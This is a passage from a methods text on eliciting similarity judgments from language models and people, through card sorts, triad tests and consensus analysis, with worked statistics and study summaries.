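With the two better formats, an average of 11 to 12 cards had to move, about a third of the cards in the median study. Kuric and colleagues call this moderate agreement and consider it good enough for quick feedback on a draft but not for replacing participants.

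Mutual information makes the agreement look better than it is, because it doesn't correct for chance. If two people randomly sort 32 cards into eight piles of four, their expected score is about 0.43. The 0.50 for the individual sorts is therefore close to chance, as their adjusted Rand index of 0.10 also suggests. The group sort's adjusted Rand index of 0.42 is clearly better than chance, but it's hard to know how much higher it could be, because the human groups are noisy too, especially in the smallest study, which had 13 participants. The agreement between two random halves of the human participants would be a useful benchmark.

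GPT-4o did worse when it simulated individuals, even though the human result came from averaging individuals. Some of its simulated sorts looked like random noise, and in 5 of the 28 studies it gave every participant the same sort. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for all participants in a single answer, which takes 1,156 lines for 34 cards and 34 participants. Prompting for each person separately might work better, although Qiu and colleagues did that for word lists and still got too little variety.

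In the group sorts, GPT-4o often made groups that were too general. In a study about finance, it put a large share of the cards under "Financial operations", whereas people made several smaller groups based on which operations they expected to find together. In another study, it put commercial materials under "Sales & marketing", while people spread them across the topics they belonged to. But when a few cards shared a narrow logical feature, the model tended to put them in a separate group, while people combined them with other cards that served a similar purpose.

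Both patterns suggest that the model grouped cards by what their labels mean, while people grouped them partly by how they would use them. People also gave their groups many different names, but often didn't use the model's more general ones.

The four models had similar mutual information scores: Claude 0.73, Gemini 0.72, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek 0.68. Only the difference between Claude and DeepSeek was statistically significant. Scores depended more on the cards than on the model, averaging 0.78 in studies with simple labels and 0.64 in those with difficult labels. The match was perfect for one set of 10 simple cards and worst, at 0.42, for a set of 55 with complex labels. All four models are from early 2025 or before, so newer models may well do better on the long and technical sets.

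### 274 phrases in one prompt

In *Inductive Categorization for Conceptual Analysis with LLMs*, the lexicographers Isaacs, Chambó and León-Araúz tried a much larger sort, using 274 phrases from humanitarian reports that named causes of forced displacement, such as "evacuation orders", "extreme poverty" and "oil and gas projects". Two annotators sorted the phrases independently and then agreed on 34 categories. The researchers gave the whole list to four models that they could run on their own computers: Magistral Small and three sizes of DeepSeek R1. Each model sorted the list 40 times. The researchers allowed up to four categories per phrase and instructed the models never to omit a phrase.

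The models omitted many of the phrases. The largest DeepSeek model placed 57% of them on average, Magistral 44%, the middle DeepSeek model 39% and the smallest only 4%. The more complete sorts were often useless too. Only three runs included every phrase, all by the largest DeepSeek model, and each had a category that contained all 274, while the largest human category had 48.

These runs are extreme cases of lumping. A pile of 274 phrases contains 37,401 pairs, while the categories the annotators agreed on contain at most about 3,500. Averaging a few such runs with the better ones would produce a matrix in which everything is similar to everything else.

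Isaacs and colleagues also scored how well each sort matched the agreed categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.06, and their best run at the normal temperature reached almost 0.20. The two annotators who wrote the agreed categories scored only 0.16 to 0.33 on their own individual sorts, so the best model runs matched the categories about as well as the weaker human sorts did.

Those runs also found most of the larger human categories. Some runs added categories that the researchers had not thought of but found useful, such as "Terrorism and insurgency". Others contained near-duplicates, like "Infrastructure and development" next to "Infrastructure development", and one had a category called "Title".

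### Checking a model's piles

A person sorting cards can spread them out on a table, look at them all and move one at the last moment. A model reads the items in a fixed order and writes its piles one after another. Unless it reasons or revises first, it can't go back and add a card to an earlier pile.

The order of the items could therefore affect the groups. The risk is greatest when the researcher copies the items from a free list, because related items tend to follow each other in free lists. If "lion" and "tiger" are neighbors in the prompt, the model may group them partly for that reason. Isaacs and colleagues compared four formats for the list, such as plain lines and a table, and found no significant difference in how well the sorts matched the human categories, but this doesn't settle whether order matters. A researcher can test for an order effect by shuffling the items for every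 sample and checking whether a pair ends up together more often when its items are next to each other in the prompt.

Omissions were also the most common error in the card-sorting study. The output sometimes included a false statement that every card had been sorted. Kuric and colleagues tried asking the model to correct its mistakes, but this sometimes produced a new category containing only the missing card. They found it more efficient to rerun the original prompt until the result was complete, which was necessary for about 17% of prompts.

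Repeating the prompt until the model sorts every card is reasonable if omissions are random. But if the model tends to omit cards that fit nowhere, this keeps only the sorts in which it happened to place them. Researchers should at least report which cards were missing and how often.

Researchers who keep incomplete sorts have to be careful how they code missing items. Suppose a model produces ten sorts, six of which contain both "temple" and "shrine", always in the same pile. Counting the other four sorts as 0 gives a similarity of 0.6, although the model never separated the two. Dividing by the six sorts that contain both gives 1.0. Interviewers make a similar distinction when they set unknown cards aside instead of recording them as a pile. The lexicographers' annotators also left out 18 of the 274 phrases because they considered those 18 too generic or redundant, so a model that leaves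 out "crisis" is not necessarily making a mistake.

Kuric and colleagues found no invented items, and Isaacs and colleagues ruled them out by allowing only phrases from the list in the output. But models changed labels by correcting the grammar or replacing an apostrophe. A program that matches labels exactly would count each changed label as one omitted card and one invented card.

It also helps to try the procedure on a domain with familiar categories. *Householders’ Mental Models of Domestic Energy Consumption* describes a preliminary test in which 48 people sorted 35 foods. The researchers wanted to check that their method would find shared categories where they expected some before they used it to study how householders group electrical appliances. If a model's sorts of common foods change completely when the items are listed in a different order, its sorts of virtues or illnesses are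 not worth interpreting.

### Whose groups are they?

Kuric and colleagues wanted to predict how people would sort the cards, so every difference from people's groupings counts as an error. Their results are not direct evidence of how the models group items when they aren't imitating anyone. A model could group financial operations one way by default and still predict correctly that bank customers would group them differently.

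Isaacs and colleagues called the model an expert text annotator in their prompt but didn't ask it to simulate participants, so a difference from the human categories isn't necessarily an error. They note that their score measures whether a model could serve as a like-minded annotator, not whether its categories are correct or useful.

In the card-sorting study, telling GPT-4o about the participants made no significant difference to its accuracy, even in the eight studies with demographic details. This hints that the two kinds of sort may be close in practice, perhaps because the model mostly gave its default grouping regardless of the people it was supposed to represent. But two sorts can match the human sort equally well and still differ from each other, and even the prompt without context asked the model to imagine participants.

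A researcher could test this directly by giving the model the same items with two prompts, one asking how people would sort them and the other asking only for a sort by similarity. The researcher would collect perhaps 50 shuffled samples with each prompt and correlate the two similarity matrices. As a baseline, the researcher would split the samples from the plain prompt in half and correlate the matrices from the two halves. If the two prompts correlate as strongly as the two halves, the instruction to imitate people had no measurable effect.

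The answer format can influence the groups even with the plain prompt. In the card-sorting study, the single-sort format put the category's name before each card, so the model had to choose a name before listing any members. People can make a pile first and work out afterwards what its cards have in common. Naming first could favor general headings such as "Financial operations". It probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch with people, because GPT-4o did about equally well when it filled in a similarity matrix, which has no category names. Asking for unnamed piles first and labels afterwards would show how much the names matter.

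## Triad tests: similarity from choices among three items

In a triad test, respondents compare only three items at a time, so no item gets lost in a long list and respondents don't have to decide how many piles to make. The test also avoids rating scales. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that people therefore don't have to interpret a numerical scale in the same way or be able to say how similar two things seem to them. However, even a small domain requires many questions.

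Gatewood's students answered triads in the odd-one-out form. In the anchored form, one item is the reference and the informant says which of the other two is more like it. An odd-one-out answer contains more information because it makes two comparisons. Someone who picks bass as the odd one out of bass, trout and salmon has judged trout and salmon more alike than bass and trout, and more alike than bass and salmon. If trout is the reference and the informant says it is more like salmon than bass, the answer makes only the first comparison.

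In both forms, the other items influence which similarities count. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third item is a table, people will probably group the tomato with the milk, because both are food. If it is wine, they may group the milk with the wine. Given a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, people could group the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

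Researchers usually average over many third items to get one similarity score for each pair, so the score depends on what else is in the domain. Adding ten drinks to a list of foods would make milk and tomatoes look less alike, even if nobody had changed their mind about either.

### Choosing fewer triads

A domain of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible triads. That is 84 triads for 9 items, 341,376 for 128 items and about 1.06 billion for 1,854 items. The anchored form has three times as many questions, because each item in a triad can be the reference.

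In the full set for nine items, each pair appears in seven triads, once with every other item. A balanced incomplete block design keeps only some of the triads but still shows every pair equally often. Nine items have 36 pairs and each triad contains three, so 12 triads are enough to show every pair once. One way to find them is to write the items in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| carrot | potato | turnip |
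| pea | bean | lentil |
| spinach | lettuce | cabbage |

The rows and columns give six triads. The diagonals give the other six, if each diagonal continues on the opposite side when it reaches an edge. For example, one diagonal is carrot, bean and cabbage, and another is potato, lentil and spinach.

This design's weakness is that each pair appears with only one third item. Carrot and potato appear together only with turnip, so informants may choose carrot and turnip as the most similar pair, even if they would have chosen carrot and potato with almost any other third item. Shuffling the vegetables in the square for each informant solves this by varying the third item that appears with each pair. A researcher can also use 24 or 36 triads, which show every pair two or three times. Burton and Nerlove (1976), in *Balanced Designs for Triad Tests*, used nine vegetable names to test how reliable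 such designs are, and compared several balanced and unbalanced ones.

A language model can easily answer all 84 questions, but a very large domain can have a billion triads, too many to ask about. For such domains, researchers ask about a random sample of triads and use a statistical model to estimate the answers to the rest.

### From choices to a map

Counting votes for each pair, as in the example of the four fish, works well only if every pair appears often. THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of objects with photographs of each, has 1.7 million possible pairs. Researchers have collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of these objects from online workers, but each pair still appears only about eight times. If people choose a pair in three of eight triads, its true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 75%.

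An embedding makes better use of the data because it estimates the positions of all the objects together. If people often put lions with tigers and tigers with leopards, lions will end up near leopards even if few triads included both.

Ordinal embedding does this with distances. It uses only the order of the similarities, as nonmetric scaling does, but works directly from the choices instead of from a finished matrix. In one common version, the crowd-kernel model, the probability that an informant judges trout more like salmon than like bass is

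(μ + *b*²) / (2μ + *s*² + *b*²),

where *s* is the distance from trout to salmon, *b* is the distance from trout to bass, and μ sets how noisy the choices are. If *s* is 1, *b* is 3 and μ is 1, the probability is 10/12, or 83%. If the distances are equal, it is 50%. A program starts with arbitrary positions and moves the points step by step to make the observed choices more probable.

Zheng and colleagues developed a different method, sparse positive similarity embedding, for THINGS. It represents each object as a list of non-negative numbers, and the similarity *S* of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that people choose a pair is exp(*S*) for that pair, divided by the sum of exp(*S*) over all three pairs.

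Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink:

| | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Tomato** | 2 | 0 |
| **Milk** | 1 | 2 |
| **Wine** | 1 | 2 |
| **Table** | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. When the third item is the table, the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so people pair tomato with milk 79% of the time. When it is wine, tomato and wine also have a similarity of 2, but milk and wine have a similarity of 5, and the probability that people pair tomato with milk falls to 5%.

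So the method can reproduce Zheng and colleagues' example even though the similarity of tomato and milk stays the same. The third item affects the choice only by creating competing pairs. If seeing a lipstick made people pay more attention to the color of a tomato, the method would miss that.

The fitting procedure also penalizes the sum of the embedding's values, which makes the embedding sparse by pushing most of them to zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and 1.45 million judgments, and kept 49 dimensions. A typical object had a nonzero value on 14 of them. Because the values can't be negative, a researcher can read each one as the degree to which an object has some property, and can often name the property by looking at the objects with the highest values on that dimension.

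### How predictable people are

Some triads have an obvious answer, such as "cat, dog, candelabra", but others don't, such as "knife, table, candelabra" (both examples are from Muttenthaler and colleagues). People disagree about the second triad, so even a perfect model of their similarity judgments can't predict every answer to it.

To measure how much people disagree, the THINGS researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triads and calculated the share of people who gave the most popular answer. Suppose 24 of 25 people (96%) agree on one triad and only 10 of 25 (40%) agree on another. Someone who always predicted the most popular answer would be right 68% of the time on average. For the actual triads, the average was about 67%. This is the ceiling, the best accuracy that any prediction of individual answers can reach, compared with 33% for random guessing.

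The estimate is probably a little high. If 25 people guessed at random, the most popular answer would still get about 43% of the votes, so triads on which people have no shared preference look more predictable than they are.

Zheng and colleagues' embedding predicted 63.7% of new answers, close to the ceiling, while vectors derived from text reached only 49%. In a harder test with 48 objects from different categories, the embedding predicted 59% of individual answers, but its similarities for pairs of objects correlated at 0.90 with those measured from people's choices. The correlation was high because disagreements between individuals largely average out over many triads. It's therefore a mistake to compare one study's accuracy with another's correlation.

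The ceiling also varies with the items. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and 18 people judged 1,193 triads of images that showed the same shape in 32 different materials. GPT-4o agreed with the people on 47% of the triads. This could be a poor match or a fairly good one, depending on how often the people agreed with one another.

### Two models and 4.7 million triads

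Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest triad study of language models, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They gave two models, both now very old, the same 4.7 million triads that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 got the objects' names with short descriptions from dictionaries and similar sources, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 got photographs.

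Du and colleagues fitted a sparse positive embedding to each model's choices and compared it with the human one:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices by the same informants predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret, of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
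| Dimensions that closely match a human one, of 66 | 31 | 42 | – |

The category result is good evidence that the choices were organized. Du and colleagues assigned each object to the category whose other members had the most similar average values, and chance performance was about 10%. Many of the models' dimensions also had clear themes, such as animals, food or vehicles. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to random representations, which produced dimensions they could not interpret.

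The number of dimensions is equal because Du and colleagues kept the top 66 for each model to match the 66 in the human embedding, although predictions had stopped improving noticeably at about 60. "Closely match" is a generous description, since it means a correlation above 0.4.

The human embedding had dimensions for red, white and black and for shapes such as tubes. ChatGPT-3.5's embedding lacked these but separated vegetables from fruits, livestock from wild animals, and frozen treats from hot drinks. People probably know these distinctions too, but they seldom based their choices on them when comparing photographs.

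The comparison with ChatGPT-3.5 mixes the difference between people and the model with a difference in what they were given, because people saw unlabeled photographs and the model received only text. A dictionary definition of a fire extinguisher may not mention that it is red. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the particular images, with details such as color and texture, brought a model's choices closer to people's. Researchers would have to give people the written descriptions as well to find out how much of the gap is due to the model.

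### Words with almost nothing in common

Most objects in THINGS belong to an obvious category, which helps any informant who knows the categories. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) used triads in which knowing the categories doesn't help, such as "hyena, radish, somersault". The 100 "remote triads" consisted of randomly chosen nouns of similar frequency and concreteness, with no direct association between them. Forty fluent English speakers had picked the most related pair in each triad.

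When participants judged remote triads, the answers from one half of them correlated at above 0.90 with those from the other half. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that any two things are alike in countless ways, so similarity means little until someone says in what respect. If this were a serious problem for ordinary judgments, the participants' answers should have looked random.

De Deyne asked GPT-4 to explain how each pair in a triad was related and then rate the pair from 0 to 20, instead of choosing one pair. Dividing each rating by the triad's total gives the predicted share of human votes, so ratings of 12, 6 and 2 become 60%, 30% and 10%. These predictions correlated at 0.84 with the actual shares. The correlation was 0.52 for word2vec, an older text-based model, and 0.76 for a network built from people's word associations.

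De Deyne also tested closely related words, such as different fruits or different emotions. GPT-4's correlations were 0.81 for concrete words and 0.77 for abstract ones. Its correlation was highest for remote triads, whose words have the least in common, but the uncertainty intervals for remote and concrete triads overlap, so the difference between those two is uncertain.

When GPT-4 saw only two words at a time, the correlation for remote triads was 0.85, almost the same as with all three. The third word was therefore unnecessary for useful ratings. This fits the sparse embedding's assumption that each pair has a fixed similarity and the third item only offers alternatives. That assumption may not hold for items with several striking properties, like the tomato.

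The wording mattered more for some kinds of words. De Deyne compared ratings of relatedness, where the prompt's example score for "cold" and "hot" was 19, with ratings of similarity, where it was 4. Relatedness ratings better predicted people's choices for remote triads, while similarity ratings better predicted them for concrete words of the same category. Asking only which words "go together" may therefore produce a different structure from asking which are alike.

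### The order of the items

A language model may choose an item partly because of its place in the prompt. How much this distorts the results depends on how the researcher orders the items. Suppose the fish are always in alphabetical order and the model tends to name the first one as the odd one out. The model will then choose bass more often than tuna because of the order, and the map will show this as a difference in similarity.

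Putting the items in random order turns this bias into noise, which asking more questions can reduce. A better solution is to ask every question in several orders. Three orders are enough to put each item in each position once, so the full set for nine items requires 252 prompts instead of 84. An anchored question needs only two orders. If swapping the two options changes the answer, the researcher can count half a vote for each.

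De Deyne used all six orders of every triad and added up the ratings. Du and colleagues reused the triads from the human study and did not report an analysis by position, but one of their results suggests that it would be worthwhile. To estimate the ceilings for the two models, they repeated 1,000 triads 14 to 25 times each with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.01. At this temperature, an answer that scores just 0.1 higher than its rival is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The repeated answers should have been almost identical, but the estimated ceilings were only 65% and 74%.

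Companies' servers can introduce some randomness even at a temperature near 0, though this much would be surprising. Alternatively, the order of the objects may have changed between repetitions. In that case the ceilings partly measure position bias, and an embedding that reaches 87% of such a ceiling may be less impressive than it sounds. Reporting how often a model picks the first, second and third item would be easy and would help settle the question.

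### What makes a model's choices human-like?

Du and colleagues studied two models in depth. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 models with publicly available files to find out which features of a model predict human-like structure. The researchers asked each model 35,000 anchored questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" about 128 objects from THINGS, such as "lion", "banjo" and "taxi".

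This is only about 3% of the possible questions. Theory suggests that the number needed grows with the number of items times the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the number of items. With 128 items, 30 dimensions and a base-2 logarithm, that gives 128 × 30 × 7, or 26,880. The theory doesn't fix the multiplier, so this is a rule of thumb, and the researchers added a margin. They also held out 20% of the answers to check the fit.

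They then made an ordinal embedding for each model and used Procrustes comparison to measure the proportion of variance in the human embedding that each model's embedding explained. The proportion ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model, to 0.492 for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of the score, adding about 0.13 with the other features held constant. The raw differences were sometimes much larger. For example, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.143 before this training and 0.460 after it. Models with wider internal layers and longer context windows also scored higher. Larger models did better on average, but size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the other features. The main results were similar for 213 emotion words.

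Some of the other results are fragile. Models with more attention heads (parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) scored higher when the researchers looked at this feature alone, but lower when they controlled for the others. Training on images made no difference alone and predicted lower scores with controls, but the sample included few models trained this way. The paper's list of models also cites the wrong source for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, giving a 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B instead. It lists the hidden dimension, or width, of Gemma 3 270M as 2,048 instead of 640. If the regression used such figures, its results on width need to be redone.

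It's also unclear whether instruction tuning reorganized the model's concepts or only taught the model to answer the question. A base model that often doesn't answer the question will produce a poor map even if it represents lions and banjos well. Scores on a benchmark of instruction following correlated with human-likeness at 0.68, which is compatible with both explanations.

The human embedding came from odd-one-out judgments of photographs, while the models answered anchored questions about words. Studdiford and colleagues applied both embedding methods to the same human answers about 77 concepts and got almost identical results, with an *R*² of 0.99. But this comparison doesn't test the effect of using words instead of photographs. Giving the written questions to a second group of people would provide a human benchmark for the score of 0.49.

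More capable models were not always more human-like. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the 77, scored lower than some of them. FastText, a small system that gives each word a fixed position based on the words that appear near it in text, did notably well. So a model doesn't need sophisticated reasoning to place these objects roughly where people do, and much of the information must be present in ordinary patterns of word use. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) raises a related doubt about shared structure in general, since all the data AI systems learn from come from people living in human conditions.

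### Likeness to people and fit to the model

A low score for human-likeness has at least two possible explanations. The model may answer at random, in which case the map shows nothing. It may also have a stable structure that differs from people's, in which case the method has worked if the goal is to learn how the model organizes a domain.

To distinguish them, a researcher has to test the map on the model's own answers. Du and colleagues did this by predicting ChatGPT-3.5's new choices from an embedding of its earlier ones. The 56.7% in the table measures how well the embedding captures the model's behavior, and doesn't depend on human judgments of the objects. The number of dimensions that match human ones measures likeness to people. Gemini did better than ChatGPT-3.5 on both measures, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that grouped objects strictly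 by the first letter of their names would be highly predictable but not at all human-like.

Even a map that predicts every choice describes only how the model answers triad questions. Du and colleagues examined two open models more closely. In one of them, Qwen2-VL, similarities based on the model's choices matched people's much more closely than similarities based on its internal features did.

Anchored questions allow another check that needs neither people nor an embedding. The researcher asks about the same three items three times, with a different one as the reference each time. A model might answer that trout is more like salmon than like tuna, that salmon is more like tuna than like trout, and that tuna is more like trout than like salmon. These answers are circular, so no map can satisfy all three. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular, so a model that guesses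 at random will produce circles in 25% of triads. A much lower rate shows that the model's answers are systematic.

Consistent choices could still reflect the position of the options. If the options are in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first one never produces a circle, because it always prefers the pair that comes first in the alphabet. With the options in random order, the same model produces circles 25% of the time, as often as a model that guesses.

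## Consensus analysis: estimating shared answers from agreement

A researcher can average people's sorts or triad choices into a map even if the people have little in common. An average of doctors' and traditional healers' answers about illness, for example, might describe nobody's view. Consensus analysis, the last step in the study of fish names, is a way to check for this problem.

Consensus analysis came out of an argument about fieldwork. In 1983, Derek Freeman published a book disputing Margaret Mead's account of Samoa, and anthropologists had to ask how to tell which ethnographer was right. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a formal test for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They drew on a study in which Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked what kind of manioc each plant was. The informants who agreed most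 with other people also gave the most consistent answers when Boster repeated the questions, which suggested that they knew the most about manioc.

### Three assumptions

Romney and colleagues assume that every question has one answer that applies to all informants, and these answers form the answer key. The researcher doesn't need to know the key in advance, and it doesn't have to be scientifically correct. If a community believes that cold air causes a disease, that is the answer on its key.

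Consensus analysis also assumes that, given the answer key, informants answer independently. Two people may agree because both know the answer or through a lucky guess, but not because one copied the other.

The third assumption is that an informant's competence is the same for every question, so no question is harder than another. Competence, *D*, is the probability that the informant knows the answer. The basic version of the method also assumes that informants who don't know the answer guess, and are equally likely to pick any of the options.

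### From agreement to competence

An informant with competence *D* knows the answer with probability *D* and otherwise guesses among *L* options, with probability 1/*L* of being correct. The probability of a correct answer is therefore *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*. For a competence of 0.7 and five options, that is 0.7 + 0.06, or 0.76.

A teacher who has the key can work backwards from a student's score to *D*. An anthropologist without the key sees only how often two informants agree. If their competences are *D*₁ and *D*₂, both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they agree. In every other case at least one of them guesses, and a random guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/*L*, whatever that answer is. The expected share of matching answers, *m*, is

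*m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*,

which rearranges to

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*Lm* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

The right-hand side is the two people's agreement corrected for guessing, and it equals the product of their competences. It is 0 if they match only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always match.

A single pair isn't enough to separate the two competences, because 0.72 could be 0.9 × 0.8 or 1 × 0.72. A third informant solves this. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess answer 100 yes-no questions:

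| Pair | Matching answers | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Sam | 86 | 0.72 |
| Rosa and Tess | 77 | 0.54 |
| Sam and Tess | 74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying Rosa's two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. Sam's and Tess's competences cancel out, so 0.81 is Rosa's competence squared, and her competence is 0.9. Sam's is then 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Tess's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

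Three informants give three equations for three unknowns, so some set of competences usually fits perfectly, and the fit doesn't test the assumptions. Twenty informants give 190 equations for 20 unknowns. No set of competences will satisfy them all exactly, so a program uses a form of factor analysis to find the set whose products come closest to the observed agreements.

### Weighing the answers

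Once the researcher has the competences, they can use Bayes' theorem to estimate the answers. Suppose Rosa answers yes to a question, and Sam and Tess answer no. With two options, the probability of being right is 0.95 for Rosa, 0.9 for Sam and 0.8 for Tess. If the answer on the key is yes, the probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.019. If the answer is no, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.036. Starting from even odds, the probability of yes is 0.019/(0.019 + 0.036), or about 0.35.

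The majority answer is only slightly more probable here. If Tess's competence were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the probability of "yes" would be 0.53, and Rosa's answer would be more probable than the one the other two gave.

For yes-no questions, this is the same as a vote in which each person's weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*). Rosa's weight is 2.94, compared with 2.20 for Sam and 1.39 for Tess. Someone with a competence of 0 has no weight. The calculation treats the estimated competences as exact, so the probabilities are somewhat too close to 0 or 1 when there are few informants or questions.

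### Trivia with a hidden key

To check the method against known answers, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-false general-knowledge questions, such as whether Albany is the capital of New York, and analyzed the responses without the answer key. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. With only four of the students, two who scored well and two who scored poorly, it still got 37 right. All three errors were on questions where the four students split evenly.

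Fieldworkers rarely have hundreds of informants, so these results were encouraging. Romney and colleagues calculated that, if the model's assumptions hold, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of true-false questions with 99% confidence. At an average competence of 0.5, it takes 23 informants.

Using the answers of all 41 students, the method got only one question wrong, which was about the actor who played Spartacus. Most of the students thought it was Burton. Adding more students wouldn't have helped, because those who didn't know the answer weren't guessing at random.

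McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, deal with this kind of error by also asking people to predict how others will answer. One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but a majority may answer yes if most people know only that Philadelphia is a large and famous city. People who know about Harrisburg can expect many others to answer yes, so "yes" tends to get fewer votes than people predict. Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted can therefore identify the correct answer even when only a minority gives it.

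An anthropologist may not want this correction. If everyone in a village shares a mistaken belief about a disease, that belief is part of what the anthropologist is trying to describe. The word "competence" is a little misleading because it refers here to knowledge of the group's answers, not of the facts.

### The eigenvalue ratio

The method will calculate competences for any group, so a researcher needs to check whether the results are meaningful. The usual check compares the first two eigenvalues of the matrix of corrected agreements. The first measures how much of the agreement a single pattern accounts for, and the second measures how much the strongest remaining pattern accounts for.

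For Rosa, Sam and Tess, each off-diagonal entry in the matrix is the product of two of their competences. If the diagonal contains their squared competences, the first eigenvalue is 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.81, and the others are 0. Real data are noisy, so the other eigenvalues won't be 0, but the first should still be much larger than the second if there is only one answer key.

Romney and colleagues asked for a first factor "several times as large" as the second. The common rule became a ratio of at least 3 to 1, but this is a convention, and Aunger (1999) notes in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* that some researchers have claimed consensus with ratios of around 2.5. The students' ratio on the trivia test was 5.1. Aunger also lists two further criteria: average competence should be reasonably high, and nobody's competence should be negative.

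When 24 people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, their answers fit the consensus model well. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, a ratio of almost 9, and the average competence was 0.82. All 24 agreed, for example, that measles is contagious and arthritis isn't.

When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. To check whether there might be two groups with different beliefs, Romney and colleagues analyzed the other 12 people separately. The first two factors were again almost equal, at 24% and 22%. The researchers concluded that these informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although many anthropologists had assumed such beliefs were cultural.

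A low ratio can mean that there are several answer keys or none, or that the questions don't belong to one domain. Competence is a probability, so it can't be negative, but its estimate can be if the informant tends to disagree with the main pattern. An estimate slightly below 0 may just be noise from someone who guesses a lot, but a clearly negative one suggests a different key or a misunderstanding, such as reading a scale upside down.

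### High ratios without one shared key

Passing the 3 to 1 rule is weaker evidence of a single culture than it seems. Suppose two equally large groups have different keys for a set of yes-no questions, and everyone has the same competence. If the keys agree on a share *q* of the questions, the expected eigenvalue ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*). Two groups that disagree about a fifth of the questions have a ratio of 4, and everyone's competence is positive. A researcher using this method would conclude that there is one culture, even if the disputed fifth contains the questions that matter most to the study.

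Unequal groups are even easier to miss. If eight people follow one answer key and two follow an unrelated one, the ratio is also 4. The two dissenters get competence scores of about 0, so they look ignorant when they may know a different tradition well.

Copying has a larger effect. Suppose three people each have a competence of 0.5, but one copies all of another's answers. The corrected agreement is 1 for the copying pair and 0.25 for each of the other pairs. The method then estimates a competence of 1 for each member of the copying pair and 0.25 for the third person. This is a serious concern when the informants are samples from one language model.

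Response bias can produce a consensus among people who share no knowledge. If two people know none of the answers but say yes 80% of the time, they match on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. The corrected agreement is 0.36, which the method converts to a competence of 0.6 for each. A group of such people would have a very high ratio and an answer key consisting of "yes" for every question. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with an analysis based on covariance, which removes this effect because the expected covariance in this example is 0.

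Differences in difficulty tend to inflate competence too. If everyone knows half of the yes-no questions and nobody knows the other half, two people match on 75% of them. The corrected agreement is 0.5, so the estimated competence is its square root, 0.71, although everyone knows only half of the answers. Romney and colleagues ran simulations that suggested the method works well despite fairly large differences in difficulty. They still warn against trusting the inferred answer to any one question too much, because that question may not belong with the others.

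### Ratings and several keys

Later versions relax some of these assumptions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes versions for ordinal answers, such as ratings from 1 to 4, and for continuous answers, such as positions on a slider.

In the continuous version, there is no sharp difference between knowing and guessing. The researcher first converts each answer *x* between 0 and 1 to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which can take any value. Each item has a consensus value *T* on this scale, and an informant forms an impression of it,

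*Y* = *T* + *ε*.

The error *ε* is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the item's difficulty divided by the informant's competence. On an item of difficulty 1, an informant with a competence of 2 will typically be within about 0.5 of the consensus, while one with a competence of 0.5 will often be off by 2. Competence here measures precision and can be greater than 1.

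The informant's answer is then *aY* + *b*, where *a* and *b* describe how that person uses the scale. Suppose three people have the same impression, *Y* = 1. Someone with no bias (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) puts the slider at 0.73. Someone who favors extreme answers (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) puts it at 0.88, and someone who tends to answer low (*a* = 1, *b* = −1) puts it at 0.5. With the continuous version, an analyst can tell that the three share the same impression, provided that each answers enough questions.

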